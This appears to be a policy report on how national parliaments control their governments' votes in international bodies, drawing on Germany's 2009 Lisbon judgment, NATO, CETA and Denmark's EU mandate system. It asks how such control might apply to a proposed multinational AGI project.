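# National parliamentary control over governments' votes in international bodies, and whether it could extend to a multinational AGI project

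## How can a parliament control a vote its government casts abroad?

Countries decide many shared matters in international bodies, from trade rules to the terms of emergency loans. Ministers, or officials who answer to them, cast the votes. Members of parliament have no seat, even when a decision will have much the same effect at home as a law they would have debated clause by clause.

Some legislatures have found ways to control these votes. Since a 2009 Constitutional Court judgment, the German government has needed parliament's consent to agree to certain European Union decisions. Danish ministers take their negotiating position to a parliamentary committee before a meeting in Brussels. The United States Congress passes statutes that specify how American representatives must vote in certain kinds of cases.

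A multinational AGI project is a proposed body through which several governments would jointly fund, oversee and make decisions about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do. The question of parliamentary control arises because governments' representatives would vote on matters such as when to deploy a model, as in the plan set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It also arises because the project could become powerful compared with any single member state, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns.

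### Who votes, and under what rule

Only ministers may vote in the Council of the European Union, where national governments meet to pass EU laws. But the ambassadors who prepare the meetings can indicate beforehand how their ministers will vote, according to the Council's *How does the Council vote?*, so a parliament that waits until the ministers meet may be too late to influence the vote.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble. Each of its 191 members has a governor, usually the finance minister or the head of the central bank. The governors normally meet once a year and leave the daily business to an Executive Board of 25 directors (IMF, 2024). Large countries have their own director, while small ones jointly elect one. The World Bank has a similar structure. Its directors may not split their votes (Forethought, *An overview of some international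 organisations, with their voting structures*, 2026), so a director who represents ten countries could not follow the instructions of ten parliaments that disagreed.

How much one country's vote matters depends on the voting rule. Under **unanimity**, every state has a veto. The EU keeps this rule for subjects its members consider sensitive, such as foreign policy, the admission of new members and the long-term budget. Abstaining does not block a decision.

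**Consensus** is close to unanimity, but it requires only that nobody present objects. NATO takes all its decisions this way and never holds a vote. The Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* recounts that during the Kosovo conflict the Greek government was plainly uncomfortable with going to war but chose not to object, and the alliance went ahead. At the World Trade Organization, any of the 166 members can block a decision. In 2024 India blocked an investment agreement that 126 members wanted to add to the organisation's rules and that would have bound only the countries that joined it. *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025) treats that refusal as the event that pushed consensus decision-making up the reform agenda.

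Majority rules take the veto away. A simple majority is more than half of the votes. A **qualified majority** is a higher threshold, often with more than one condition. Most EU laws need the support of 55% of the member states (15 of the 27), which must also represent at least 65% of the EU's population. A state that opposes such a law needs allies to block it. Under **weighted voting**, some states have more votes than others, usually because they pay more or have larger economies. Each IMF member gets the same number of basic votes, plus further votes based on its quota, which reflects the size of its economy. Weighted votes and qualified majorities are often combined. Amending the IMF's founding agreement, for example, requires 85% of the votes, and the United States is the only country with enough votes to block an amendment alone.

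Of 266 international organisations in a dataset that Forethought cites, around 45% used majority voting in the period after the Second World War, 35% used unanimity and 20% used weighted voting. These figures are rough because many organisations use different rules for different subjects. Even so, in well over half of these organisations, a parliament that fully controlled its minister's vote could still see the minister outvoted. In a weighted system, that vote might also carry little weight.

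### Approving a treaty, and what comes after

A parliament usually first deals with an international body when it considers the treaty that creates the body and lists its powers. The government has already negotiated and signed the text, and parliament approves or rejects it. Parliament gives this approval only once, but the body then meets for decades and relies on it to take decisions that bind its members.

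Suppose five countries agree to keep a shared reserve of grain against famine. One country's parliament spends a month on the treaty and approves it. An article near the end allows the reserve's board, by a two-thirds majority, to take whatever measures it needs to keep stocks adequate. In the third year the board sets a levy on each member. In the sixth, after a bad harvest, it limits private grain exports from all five countries. In the ninth it lets its inspectors enter private warehouses. The board now regulates trade as well as storing grain, but each step fits the wording of the article, and no government has gone back to its parliament for approval. That first country's minister may even have voted against the export limits and lost.

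Amendments to the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which set out what states must do about the spread of disease, bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline, so a government can accept them by doing nothing. One set became binding on 19 September 2025 for all states that had not submitted a rejection or reservation before 19 July (South Centre, 2025). The United States and a few others rejected them. The organisation's Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, is a new treaty and needs ratification by each country before it can enter into force.

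Even the one-off approval of a treaty can involve little scrutiny. British law gives Parliament 21 sitting days to consider a treaty. Hansard's official record, *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026), shows that Lord Goldsmith, the outgoing chair of the House of Lords committee that examines treaties, told the House in March 2026 that nobody could review a significant treaty in depth in that time. The House of Commons can in theory delay ratification, but governments tend to refuse it time for a debate. Goldsmith added that later amendments might escape scrutiny, depending on the procedure the government picks. He was arguing for reform, and Britain is by his own account an outlier, since most countries require their legislature's consent for at least some treaties. But a stronger vote at the start would not have helped the parliament in the grain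 example. The Public Law Project (2021), a British legal charity, was still asking for a more basic safeguard, a legal duty of transparency about treaty amendments and other decisions that governments take under a treaty.

### Does cooperation strengthen governments against parliaments?

Weak parliamentary control may stem from governments' own incentives rather than from neglect, which better procedure would cure. *Why the European Union Strengthens the State* (Moravcsik, 1994) argues that governments gain power at home by cooperating abroad, and that this gain is one of their reasons for cooperating. It treats a government as an agent with many masters, including legislators, interest groups and voters. These masters can block the government's actions or punish it later if they have the procedures to do so and know enough to judge. Moravcsik argues that international negotiation shifts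 four resources towards the government.

Parliaments lack initiative, the power to decide what comes up for negotiation, because only governments take part. By the time a parliament sees the text, every compromise in it depends on the others. Reopening one could end the deal, so the parliament must choose between accepting the text as it stands and having no agreement.

Procedure ("institutions" in Moravcsik's list) also shifts in governments' favour, because they can often choose a legal form that needs no ratification. Opponents then have to pass a law against the decision, bring down a government over a single issue, or attack the whole international body, which everyone who benefits from it will defend.

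A minister who negotiates abroad knows what the other governments would have accepted, whereas members of parliament have to take the minister's word for it. The minister can also blame an unpopular outcome on foreigners. Finally, a government can justify a policy more easily when a dozen friendly governments have endorsed it, because an opposition party will find it hard to call the policy unreasonable. Moravcsik called the result an "executive cartel", in which each government helps the others to keep control at home.

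Moravcsik argued that a government that accepts majority voting can become stronger at home, even though it can lose votes abroad. Domestic opponents can no longer stop a measure by pressuring one government, because they would need a blocking minority of states. His example is Margaret Thatcher's government, which at first opposed more majority voting in the European Community and then accepted it for the sake of the single market. On this reading, the government also gained an advantage it did not publicize, because the House of Commons had less say over trade and protectionist lobbies became easier to resist.

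Moravcsik tested the theory on four decisions, all from the European Community, including the Treaty of Rome and the founding of the European Monetary System, which is a narrow base for a claim about cooperation in general. Some of the dominance he found would exist without any international body, because cabinets in parliamentary systems normally command a majority, have the civil service to draft for them, and so tend to dominate at home anyway. Governments also do not always want to be free of parliamentary constraints. A negotiator who can truthfully say that parliament will refuse has a reason to hold out for more, a point that the political scientist Robert Putnam's work on "two-level games" had made familiar. In a debate on a trade agreement with India, several peers praised the bargaining value of being able to say "That will not wash in Westminster". Moravcsik's answer was that governments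 care more about loosening constraints at home than about using them abroad. If he is right, parliaments should not expect ministers to submit to control voluntarily.

In *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik accept that power moves but ask whether democracy is worse off for it. They argue that critics compare international bodies with an idealised parliament, when real parliaments are open to capture by small groups with a great deal at stake, such as an industry that wants protection at the expense of millions of consumers who each lose a little. Democracies already hand some decisions to courts and independent central banks for this reason. The three argue that a multilateral body can likewise restrain special interests, protect minority rights and bring more evidence into public debate. They concede that this can reduce popular participation, and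 that a body which lowers the quality of democracy deserves criticism and, where possible, reform.

The two positions can be combined. Moravcsik counted the Thatcher case as a loss of control by the legislature, and it was one. But if the Commons would have used that control to shelter a few industries, Keohane and colleagues could count the same event as a gain for the general public. The judgement therefore depends largely on whom parliament would have represented on the issue. Keohane and colleagues' defence is weakest in a case like the grain reserve. They report critics' complaint that treaty commitments can grow step by step without ratification at home. Showing that a body produces good policy does not answer that complaint, because nobody at home agreed to the later steps.

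### The devices

A parliament can try to steer a vote beforehand or hold the minister to account for it afterwards. Johansson (2010) draws this distinction in *A Matter of Context*, a study of the Swedish parliament's EU committee, and notes that a parliament cannot easily blame a minister for the result if it told the minister what to do. The table sorts the main devices by when they are used and how binding they are.

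| Device | What parliament does | When it acts | How far it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Consents, by law or resolution, before the government may vote yes | Before each vote of a listed kind | In law: no consent, no yes vote |
| Mandate | Hears a minister's negotiating position in committee and accepts or rejects it | Before each meeting | Varies by country; often a political duty more than a legal one |
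| Directed vote | Orders the representative, by statute, to vote a certain way in a described case | Once, for all later cases that fit | In law, on how the representative votes |
| Condition of consent | Attaches a requirement when it approves the treaty | Once, at the start | In law, on the government's later conduct under the treaty |
| Scrutiny reserve | Relies on a minister's undertaking not to agree until it has finished examining a proposal | Between proposal and vote | Delays agreement; leaves the minister's choice open |
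| Control of money | Grants or refuses the country's contribution | Whenever the body needs new funds | Firmly on the money, indirectly on the vote |
| Exit | Forces the country to leave, where the constitution allows parliament to do so | After decisions it cannot accept | Completely, but on membership as a whole |
| Questioning afterwards | Makes the minister explain the vote | After the vote | Not at all; the minister risks only political damage |

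These controls apply only between a parliament and its own government, so the international body will ordinarily count the minister's vote even if the minister promised parliament to vote differently.

Prior approval gives parliament precise control but takes up parliamentary time for every decision it covers. Exit takes no time until parliament needs it, but it is so drastic that threatening it over a single bad decision may not be believable. Control over funding falls between the two and can be substantial. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* puts US commitments to the IMF at about $117 billion in quota and another $44 billion in supplemental funds. A government that needs its legislature to approve sums of that size has to listen to it, but only when the international body is asking for more money.

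The wording of a parliamentary control must also fit the body's voting rule. If a law forbids a minister to vote yes without parliament's consent, the minister could obey it by abstaining under unanimity in the EU's Council, and the decision would still pass. NATO takes no votes, and a government that stays silent is treated as having agreed. A parliament that wants to stop a decision must therefore require its government to vote against it in the Council or object to it at NATO.

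## What did the German Constitutional Court require in 2009?

Germany's form of prior approval came out of a lawsuit over the Treaty of Lisbon, which EU governments signed in December 2007. The treaty widened majority voting and added several clauses that let governments later change parts of the EU treaties without drafting a new one. Both chambers of the German legislature, the elected Bundestag and the Bundesrat, where the governments of the federal states (the Länder) sit, approved the treaty and passed a companion statute on their own rights in EU affairs. Fifty-three members of the Bundestag, the parliamentary group of the Left party and several other complainants then went to court.

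The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009) upheld the treaty but found the companion statute unconstitutional because it gave the two chambers too little say. Germany could not complete its ratification until the chambers had passed a law giving themselves stronger rights. All eight judges agreed on the outcome, and seven agreed on the reasons.

Ordinary citizens could bring such a case because of how the Court understands the right to vote. The Federal Constitutional Court's own summary, *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), describes that right as part of democratic self-determination. On this view, voters are entitled to elect a parliament that still has decisions to make, and can complain if too many of those decisions move outside parliament's control.

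### From conferred powers to a duty of parliament

The Court's reasoning starts with conferral, the principle that the EU has only the powers its member states have given it. The EU treaties contain this principle, and the Court held that Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, also requires it. German authorities therefore may not give the EU the power to decide how far its own powers extend.

The Court held that the Basic Law forbids blanket authorisations. Where citizens do not decide a matter themselves, it reasoned, a decision has democratic legitimacy only if parliament can answer to them for it. Parliament cannot sensibly answer for powers whose content it could not have known when it agreed to them. But the Court accepted that an act approving a treaty can only outline a programme, and that international institutions will develop aims of their own and interpret their powers broadly,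 so it did not expect parliament to foresee everything.

Some of the Lisbon clauses came close to that line. A treaty change normally needs ratification, so parliament votes on the text before it takes effect. Under a bridging clause, however, national leaders in the European Council, or ministers in the Council, can themselves decide to move a subject from unanimity to a qualified majority. That decision must be unanimous, so Germany can always block it. The Court thought this protection too weak, because governments' representatives "may not always sufficiently realise" how much of their future veto power they are giving up. Moravcsik's theory suggests a less charitable reason for the same rule, which is that a government may know exactly what it is giving up and welcome the freedom it gains at home.

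The Court used criminal justice to show how a safeguard it had relied on could disappear without a vote in any national parliament. When it approved the Maastricht Treaty in 1993, it had answered fears about home affairs and justice by noting that decisions in that field had to be unanimous and could not become directly applicable law. Lisbon brought the field under the EU's ordinary law-making powers, and the general bridging clause allowed governments to remove the unanimity requirement where it still applied.

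Germany could refuse to accept a clause of this kind or, if the clause could be read in a way that kept parliament in control, accept it and write that control into domestic law. The Court took the second course. It held that where governments can change the treaties without ratification, the legislature shares responsibility for the change with the government, and litigants can enforce that responsibility before the Constitutional Court. The Court called this responsibility for integration (*Integrationsverantwortung*). The word "responsibility" matters because a busy or compliant parliament could choose not to use a right.

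### Which votes need a law, an approval or an instruction

Paragraphs 409 to 419 of the judgment apply this idea to each of the treaty's shortcuts, and the table shows the results. In the table, "a law" means a statute under Article 23 of the Basic Law. Such a statute needs the Bundesrat's consent, and it also needs two-thirds majorities in both chambers if the change would alter the content of the constitution.

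| Decision in the EU | What it does | What Germany's representative or government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified treaty revision, and similar clauses on subjects such as a common defence or the EU's revenue | Rewrites treaty provisions on internal policies without a full treaty conference | A law |
| General bridging clause, and the bridging clause on family law | Replaces unanimity with a qualified majority, or changes the legislative procedure | A law, before voting yes |
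| Special bridging clauses: foreign policy, labour law, environment, long-term budget, closer cooperation among some states | Does the same for a subject that the treaty names | Approval by the Bundestag, and by the Bundesrat where the rules on legislation require it |
| Flexibility clause | Lets the EU act towards a treaty objective where no article gives it the power | A law, each time |
| Extending the list of serious cross-border crimes | Widens the field in which the EU may set minimum criminal rules | A law |
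| Emergency brake: criminal justice and social security | Suspends a proposal and refers it to the European Council | Instructions from the Bundestag, and from the Bundesrat where the rules on legislation require it |

The Court required a heavier procedure for more open-ended clauses. The special bridging clauses need only an approval because the treaty already names the subjects they cover, such as certain environmental measures, so parliament could see at ratification which vetoes Germany might later lose. The flexibility clause needs more because the Court thought its possible uses were too vague for one approval in 2008 to cover them all. Its earlier version served only the common market, while the Lisbon version covers almost every EU policy except foreign and security policy. National parliaments are notified of proposals under the clause, but the treaty gives them no vote.

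Under the treaty's general bridging clause, any national parliament can stop a change by objecting within six months. The Federal Constitutional Court held that this was no substitute for ratification. When a parliament only has a right to object, its inaction lets the change through, as it does with amendments to the International Health Regulations, whereas inaction blocks the change if the government needs prior approval.

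The Court explains in paragraph 413 why it preferred the second arrangement. When the two chambers consent to a treaty change, they decide how far Germany is bound and take political responsibility to citizens for that decision. They remain responsible for how the treaty operates after they first approve it. They cannot meet this responsibility by staying silent, because members who never voted have taken no position for which voters could hold them to account. The Court also ruled out any deadline after which silence would count as approval.

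Consent given "in the abstract" fails for a related reason. Suppose a new coalition used its majority to authorise the government to agree to any bridging decision over the next four years. Members would have voted on the record, but without knowing which vetoes they were surrendering. A domestic statute would have restored the blanket authorisation that the Court had forbidden in the treaty.

### Sending troops

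The Court went further on military deployments. It has long described the German armed forces as an "army of Parliament", meaning that they may not go abroad on an operation likely to involve armed conflict unless the Bundestag agrees. The government may deploy them before the Bundestag agrees only when danger is imminent.

The Court held that the Lisbon Treaty does not let the Council call on member states' soldiers, although it allows the Council to set up missions using "civilian and military means". Even if the Treaty did give the Council that power, the Court reasoned, the Council would have to decide unanimously, so Germany would have a veto. Paragraph 388 of the judgment requires the German representative to use that veto against any proposal that would violate or circumvent the Bundestag's right to decide on a deployment.

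Without this rule, a government could vote for a mission in Brussels and then tell the Bundestag that Germany had already committed itself. The Bundestag would then have to choose, as Moravcsik described, between accepting a finished agreement and wrecking it. The Court ruled this out by adding that no agreement among EU states could create a legal duty that overrides the Bundestag's decision.

A law can authorise Germany to approve most of the decisions in the table, but not a move to majority voting on troop deployments. The Court held that the constitution bars Germany from agreeing to that change, even through an ordinary treaty revision with full ratification. Germany can still take part in other military cooperation, including joint command centres, a common pool of forces and coordinated arms purchases, as long as the Bundestag decides on each specific deployment.

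### The Integration Responsibility Act

In September 2009, within three months of the judgment, the Bundestag passed the *Integrationsverantwortungsgesetz*, or Integration Responsibility Act, which turns the Court's list into instructions for Germany's representatives in the Council and the European Council.

The Act also stops ministers from avoiding the requirement by abstaining. The judgment dealt mostly with when Germany's representative may *consent*, and had not clearly ruled out abstention. Under the Act, the representative must vote no on bridging decisions and uses of the flexibility clause until the required law or Bundestag decision exists. For a common EU defence, the Act requires a Bundestag decision before the European Council votes and a law before Germany approves the result.

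Parliament needs information to do any of this, so the government must notify both chambers as early as possible. Within two weeks of forwarding a proposal, or sooner in urgent cases, it must also explain how the proposal would affect the EU treaties and whether it is necessary. Where the Act requires a decision rather than a law, the committee on EU affairs may exercise the Bundestag's rights on its behalf, according to *Unionsvorlagen* (2026), a chapter of the Bundestag's statistical handbook.

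It is hard to establish how often parliament has used these procedures. The handbook gives the number of EU documents that the government sent to the Bundestag, 3,651 in the 2021–2025 term, but has no tally of approvals under the Act. The number of approvals is almost certainly tiny by comparison, because the Act covers only a short list of unusual decisions. This narrow scope also makes the Act workable. Only 37 Council documents came before the full chamber with a committee recommendation during the same term, so requiring a law for every vote in Brussels would have overwhelmed the chamber.

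For example, in 2018 the Council adopted new rules for elections to the European Parliament under a treaty article for which the Act requires a law. Both German chambers approved the rules in the summer of 2023 (Knecht, *Breaking with Lisbon*, 2025). The five-year delay cannot be attributed to the Act alone, because the EU treaties themselves require every member state to approve these rules, and Spain had still not done so in early 2025.

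### Two objections

Requiring parliament's involvement does not always strengthen a country's veto. Halberstam and Möllers show this with the EU's emergency brake in *The German Constitutional Court says "Ja zu Deutschland!"*. The EU decides many criminal justice proposals by qualified majority, but a state that sees a threat to fundamental aspects of its own criminal justice system can halt a proposal and send it to the European Council. The Court held that Germany's representative may use the brake only on parliament's instructions, which limits when Germany can use this protection.

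The government therefore cannot use the brake if parliament wants the proposal to go ahead, is deadlocked, or has not yet dealt with the matter, and the proposal proceeds. Under a bridging clause, by contrast, the veto stays in place if parliament does nothing. Halberstam and Möllers think the judges probably made European integration easier by accident. They also found a loophole in the Court's instruction requirement. It covers the German representative in the Council but not the Chancellor in the European Council, who could later agree to send the proposal back and release the brake.

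Part of the answer is that the Court regarded the powers over criminal law as so far-reaching that using them comes close to changing the treaty. On that view, parliament should decide whether to resist. The Act also changes the wording. Section 9 says that the representative *must* request the referral if the Bundestag so instructs, not that the representative may do so *only* then. The natural reading is that parliament can compel the government to make the request, and the government can also make it on its own initiative. But a statute cannot overrule the Court's reading of the constitution, and under paragraph 418 the government may still act only on instructions. Section 9 also covers only the request for a referral, so the loophole in the European Council remains.

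Niedobitek raises a different objection in *The Lisbon Case of 30 June 2009*. He doubts that EU law allows Germany to add its own requirements to the bridging procedure. The treaty gives national parliaments the right to object within six months, and he reads this as limiting their involvement as well as guaranteeing it. He adds that EU law presupposes that governments can act at EU level, which a government waiting for its parliament may be unable to do.

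A bridging decision requires unanimity, so a government may refuse its agreement for any reason, and one good reason is that its parliament has not consented. The six-month right lets a parliament block a change that its own government supports, which is separate from how the government forms its view. The Court also pointed to a British statute of 2008 that already required parliamentary control of such decisions.

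This reply works for any vote in which Germany has a veto, but it does not justify the Court's further claim that EU measures adopted outside the powers Germany has conferred may be inapplicable in Germany. Niedobitek regards that claim as circular, because the Court assumes the national sovereignty it is trying to prove. In practice, if a German minister voted yes without the required law, the other governments would ordinarily count the vote, but the Constitutional Court could refuse to let the result take effect in Germany.

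### Has the Court moved away from the judgment?

Responsibility for integration came before the Court again in a challenge to the European election rules of 2018. These rules require large member states to set a threshold of at least 2% of the vote for winning seats in the European Parliament. The Court had struck down German thresholds of 5% in 2011 and 3% in 2014, reasoning that the Parliament could function without them. Die Partei, a small satirical party that stood to lose its representation, brought the challenge and relied on those rulings. In February 2024 the Court unanimously dismissed it as inadmissible.

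One reason is that the threshold now came from EU law. The Court reviews such a measure only for whether it clearly exceeds EU powers or breaches the constitution's untouchable core, and it found no plausible case of either. Knecht argues that the reasoning nevertheless breaks with the 2009 judgment in two respects. First, the Court accepted without objection that the EU draws legitimacy directly from its citizens, through the European Parliament, as well as from the peoples of the member states. In 2009 it had given the European Parliament only a supporting role. Second, it treated responsibility for integration as a reason for Germany to help keep the European Parliament able to function, whereas in 2009 it had used the idea to limit integration.

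Knecht links the change to new judges. The last member of the 2009 bench left in 2020, and some prominent critics of EU power have left since. He avoids reading too much into one ruling, which may have been just a pragmatic answer to an easy case, and notes that the Court's formal tests are unchanged.

The ruling probably changes parliamentary control less than the phrase "breaking with Lisbon" suggests. Both chambers had approved the election rules, as the Act required, before the Court decided the challenge. The complaint concerned what parliament had agreed to, and nobody claimed that the government had bypassed parliament. The decision suggests that the Court may defer more to a choice parliament has made, but it gives no reason to think that the Court would now let the government act without a required law.

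### Does the rule reach bodies outside the EU?

Everything in the table rests on Article 23 of the Basic Law, which deals with the European Union. Other international bodies fall under other articles:

- **Article 59** requires a law before Germany can ratify a treaty that governs its political relations or touches matters of federal legislation.
- **Article 24(1)** allows Germany to transfer sovereign powers to international organisations by law.
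- **Article 24(2)** allows it to join a system of mutual collective security, such as NATO, and to accept limits on its sovereignty there.

All of these involve parliament at the start. Whether they involve it again later is a harder question, which the Court had faced before the Lisbon case. In April 1999 NATO's leaders adopted a new Strategic Concept, which stated the alliance's purposes and gave more room to crisis operations beyond defending its members' territory. The German government agreed to it without a vote in the Bundestag. The parliamentary group of the PDS, a left-wing party, argued that adopting the Concept amounted to changing the NATO treaty and so needed a law under Article 59.

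The Court rejected the claim in November 2001. It held that the Strategic Concept did not amend the treaty, and that a government may help an alliance develop in this way without returning to parliament. But the government must stay within the programme that parliament approved, and the alliance must continue to serve peace. If the government goes beyond the programme, it violates the Bundestag's rights, and the Bundestag can go to court.

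The 2009 judgment cites this ruling in paragraph 413 to support the idea that parliament's consent settles Germany's obligations and carries political responsibility. In practice, however, the Bundestag has much weaker control over the government in NATO than in the EU. The Bundestag must vote before the government agrees to any of the listed EU changes. In NATO, it can complain afterwards that the government has gone too far, and must then persuade a court that a loosely worded treaty did not allow what was done. One justification for the difference is that a Strategic Concept creates no law inside Germany, whereas EU decisions often do. A Strategic Concept can still have large consequences, but the Bundestag has separate protection against the gravest of them because the rule on troop deployments applies to NATO as well as the EU.

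Under Article 24(2), Germany may give up control of its forces only within a system of collective security. The Court said in 2009 that the EU was not yet such a system. Halberstam and Möllers noted that this might make a German naval mission off Africa unconstitutional, since the ships were under joint EU command.

The boundary of Article 23 is not sharp. According to the Bundestag handbook, the Court held in 2012 that separate treaties count as EU matters if they supplement EU law or are especially close to it, which gives the Bundestag extensive rights to information about them. Article 23 would not cover a body with no such link to the EU.

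### Committees that can change an agreement

The problem of the grain reserve arises in a real treaty, CETA, the trade agreement between Canada and the EU and its member states. CETA set up a Joint Committee that can make binding decisions, including some changes to the agreement and its annexes. The committee consists of representatives of Canada and the EU, so Germany has no vote of its own there. Germany's influence comes earlier, when ministers in the Council decide what position the EU will take.

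In October 2016 opponents of CETA asked the Court to stop the German government from approving the agreement. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Applications for a preliminary injunction in the "CETA" proceedings unsuccessful* (2016) records that it refused but attached conditions. The think tank cep's *CETA clears constitutional court hurdle* reports that the agreement could apply provisionally only in areas indisputably within the EU's powers. Hoffmann's *Das CETA-Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* identifies two further safeguards: democratic legitimation for the agreement's committees, and Germany's ability to end provisional application by itself. The Court suggested that the Council could settle the EU's position in the committees unanimously, which would give the German minister a veto. It did not require a Bundestag vote on each committee decision.

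The final ruling on provisional application came in February 2022, and the Court again found for the government. *Fragen zum Beschluss des Bundesverfassungsgerichts vom 9. Februar 2022 zur vorläufigen Anwendung* (2022), by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), sets out the test the judges applied. German authorities may not take part in creating an EU measure that plainly and seriously oversteps the EU's powers, or that touches the constitution's protected core. The Council's decision passed this test because ministers had narrowed it before Germany voted for it.

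The research service then applied the test to a real committee decision, a proposed agreement on recognising architects' qualifications. The Court had doubted whether the EU held all the necessary powers in this field. Before its minister voted yes in the Council, the government would therefore have to examine whether the EU was seriously overstepping its powers in this case. This legal limit on a German vote differs from the 2009 rule because it depends on the government's check of whether the measure is lawful. If it is, the minister may agree to it regardless of the Bundestag's view.

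Campaigners read more into the ruling. In *German Federal Constitutional Court ruling on CETA* (2022), foodwatch, one of the organisations behind the complaints, announced that the Joint Committee may not decide without the German government and the Bundestag. It had just lost its case and had an interest in finding a victory in the Court's reasoning. Nine months later, on the day the Bundestag was due to vote on CETA, Verfassungsblog's *Demokratie in der Supra-EU* (2022) still called on the Court to set clear limits on government by treaty committee.

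An opposition party also cannot easily make the Bundestag use its powers. The Left party's group challenged a position statement on CETA that the Bundestag had adopted in 2016. In 2021 the Court dismissed the case as inadmissible because the group had not shown a possible violation of its own rights (Federal Constitutional Court, *Unsuccessful application in Organstreit proceedings concerning the EU-Canada Comprehensive Economic and Trade*, 2021). Parliament may have a duty to exercise its responsibility for integration, but a majority that supports the government has considerable freedom in how it performs that duty.

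A new body founded by its own treaty, as a multinational AGI project might be, would thus start out closer to NATO than to the EU in German law. Germany would need a law to join, and another if the treaty itself changed. It is less clear whether the Bundestag would have to approve decisions taken under the treaty. The Court observed in paragraph 237 of the 2009 judgment that any international organisation tends to develop independently once states have created it, but it based the requirement of a parliamentary vote before each listed step on Article 23, which concerns the EU. It has not said whether the same requirement would apply to a non-EU body with equally open-ended powers. Even without a ruling, the Bundestag could require prior approval in the law by which Germany joined or in a statute passed alongside it, as it did for certain votes in the euro rescue funds.

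## How does Denmark's mandate system work, and does it bind ministers?

Denmark's parliament, the Folketing, began to control its ministers' votes in Brussels after a dispute over the price of pork, then a very important Danish export. Denmark joined the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, in January 1973. About a month later, a minister came home from the Council with a result that most parties in the Folketing would not accept, according to *How to make parliamentary scrutiny more effective* by Rickers Olesen, who represented the Danish parliament in Brussels. *Der Europaausschuss des dänischen Folketing* (Schymik 2008) identifies the minister as Ib Frederiksen, a Social Democrat in charge of agriculture. The opposition accused him of failing to keep the Folketing properly informed about the talks.

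When a government agrees to something in the Council, it commits its country to applying it, so the Folketing needed a way to object before the meeting. The law on joining the Community only obliged the government to inform a parliamentary committee about certain proposals. On 29 March 1973 that committee, now the European Affairs Committee, issued guidelines that went further, and the government accepted them. Before negotiating on a decision of major significance, the government would present its position to the committee orally. If the committee found no majority against the position, the government would negotiate on that basis. The guidelines also required the procedure to respect both the Folketing's influence and the government's freedom to negotiate. The committee still works under these rules, which about 30 later reports have supplemented.

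### From proposal to vote

The secretariat of Folketingets Europaudvalg has combined the reports into one guide, *Folketingets behandling af EU-sager*, which readers can use to follow a proposal through the system.

When the European Commission proposes a directive (a law that each member state must carry out through its own legislation), the responsible Danish ministry assesses it and sends the Folketing a note. The note is due within four weeks of the Danish version reaching the Council. It covers the directive's effect on Danish law, its cost, the government's provisional view and, where possible, the views of other governments. Civil servants must write it in plain Danish, and their guide lists everyday words to use instead of Latinate ones.

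The government decides whether a proposal is important enough to need a mandate or whether it can just inform the committee. Schymik found that governments usually consulted the committee when in doubt, though they could have used this discretion to avoid seeking mandates. Ministers should normally brief the committee on a proposal at least once before seeking a mandate.

Eight days before the committee meets, the government sends an updated note on every item on the Council's agenda. If the Council decides by qualified majority, the government should also say in the note whether Denmark looks likely to lose the vote or could help to form a blocking minority. In a separate note, it tells members how much importance it expects to attach to each of its demands, graded as "weight", "great weight" or "decisive weight". Only "decisive weight" commits the government to anything definite, because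 it means Denmark will vote against the proposal unless the demand is met.

The minister then presents the mandate in person, usually on the Friday of the week before the Council meets. Most meetings are open to the public, though the committee and the government can agree to close one. Members ask questions, and each party's EU spokesperson says whether the party objects. A minister who expects objections may change the position during the meeting. The chair counts the seats of the parties that have objected, without holding a vote, and announces whether there is a majority against the mandate.

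If negotiations in the Council fundamentally change a proposal, or produce a compromise that differs substantially from the mandate, the minister may have to return to the committee for a revised one. A June 2025 agenda (Folketingets Europaudvalg, 2025) listed the economy minister as presenting a revised mandate on the EU's customs reform, which the Commission had proposed in 2023. Members had already put written questions to the government, including one about a plan to make online marketplaces responsible for collecting duty on the goods they sell.

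This procedure covers part of what Denmark does in the EU, but not foreign and security policy, where the government only has to inform the committee. For technical decisions that the Commission takes with committees of national officials, the government can use a "standard mandate", a note setting out how it will vote in a group of similar cases. It reports once a year on how it voted, and the parliamentary committee can ask to see any individual case. Germany's Constitutional Court refused to let parliament consent to treaty changes in the abstract. That objection is weaker for standard mandates because these decisions apply criteria already set out in an EU law.

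The committee also handles World Trade Organization business under the same criteria, so a minister may need a mandate there too. The method does not depend on EU law, and the Folketing could apply it to another international body by agreement with the government.

### Why the chair counts only opponents

The Folketing has 179 seats, and a mandate fails only if parties with at least 90 of them clearly oppose it (a "negative majority"). A party does not count as an opponent if its spokesperson criticises the mandate without rejecting it, says nothing, or misses the meeting. A party with no seat on the committee counts as an opponent only if it has told the chair in advance that it objects. The chair assumes that all of a party's members would vote in the chamber as their spokesperson indicates.

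Danish governments take and hold office on the same principle. They do not need a majority behind them, as long as there is no majority against them. *The Danish Parliament and EU affairs* (Rittelmeyer, 2025) calls this "negative parliamentarism". Most Danish governments have been minority governments, and the present one took office in June 2026 with 82 seats (Devereux, 2026, *New Danish government coalition ends record deadlock*). The other parties and independents hold 97, so the government can get a mandate if members holding eight of those seats do not object. If the rule required a majority in favour, those members would have to vote yes. A party that has promised its voters to resist Brussels may be willing not to object to a mandate, even if endorsing it would lose the party too many voters.

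The difference matters because a Danish government often cannot rely on its usual allies to support it on EU business. Rickers Olesen explains that right-wing governments have often depended on the far right to pass domestic legislation, and left-wing governments on the far left, but that both extremes tend to oppose EU proposals. The government therefore needs a separate majority on EU matters, and it finds out at the weekly meeting whether it has one. Jensen, Nedergaard and Jopp (2016) compared Denmark with Germany and also found that whether a country has minority or majority governments helps to explain how it arrives at its position in the Council.

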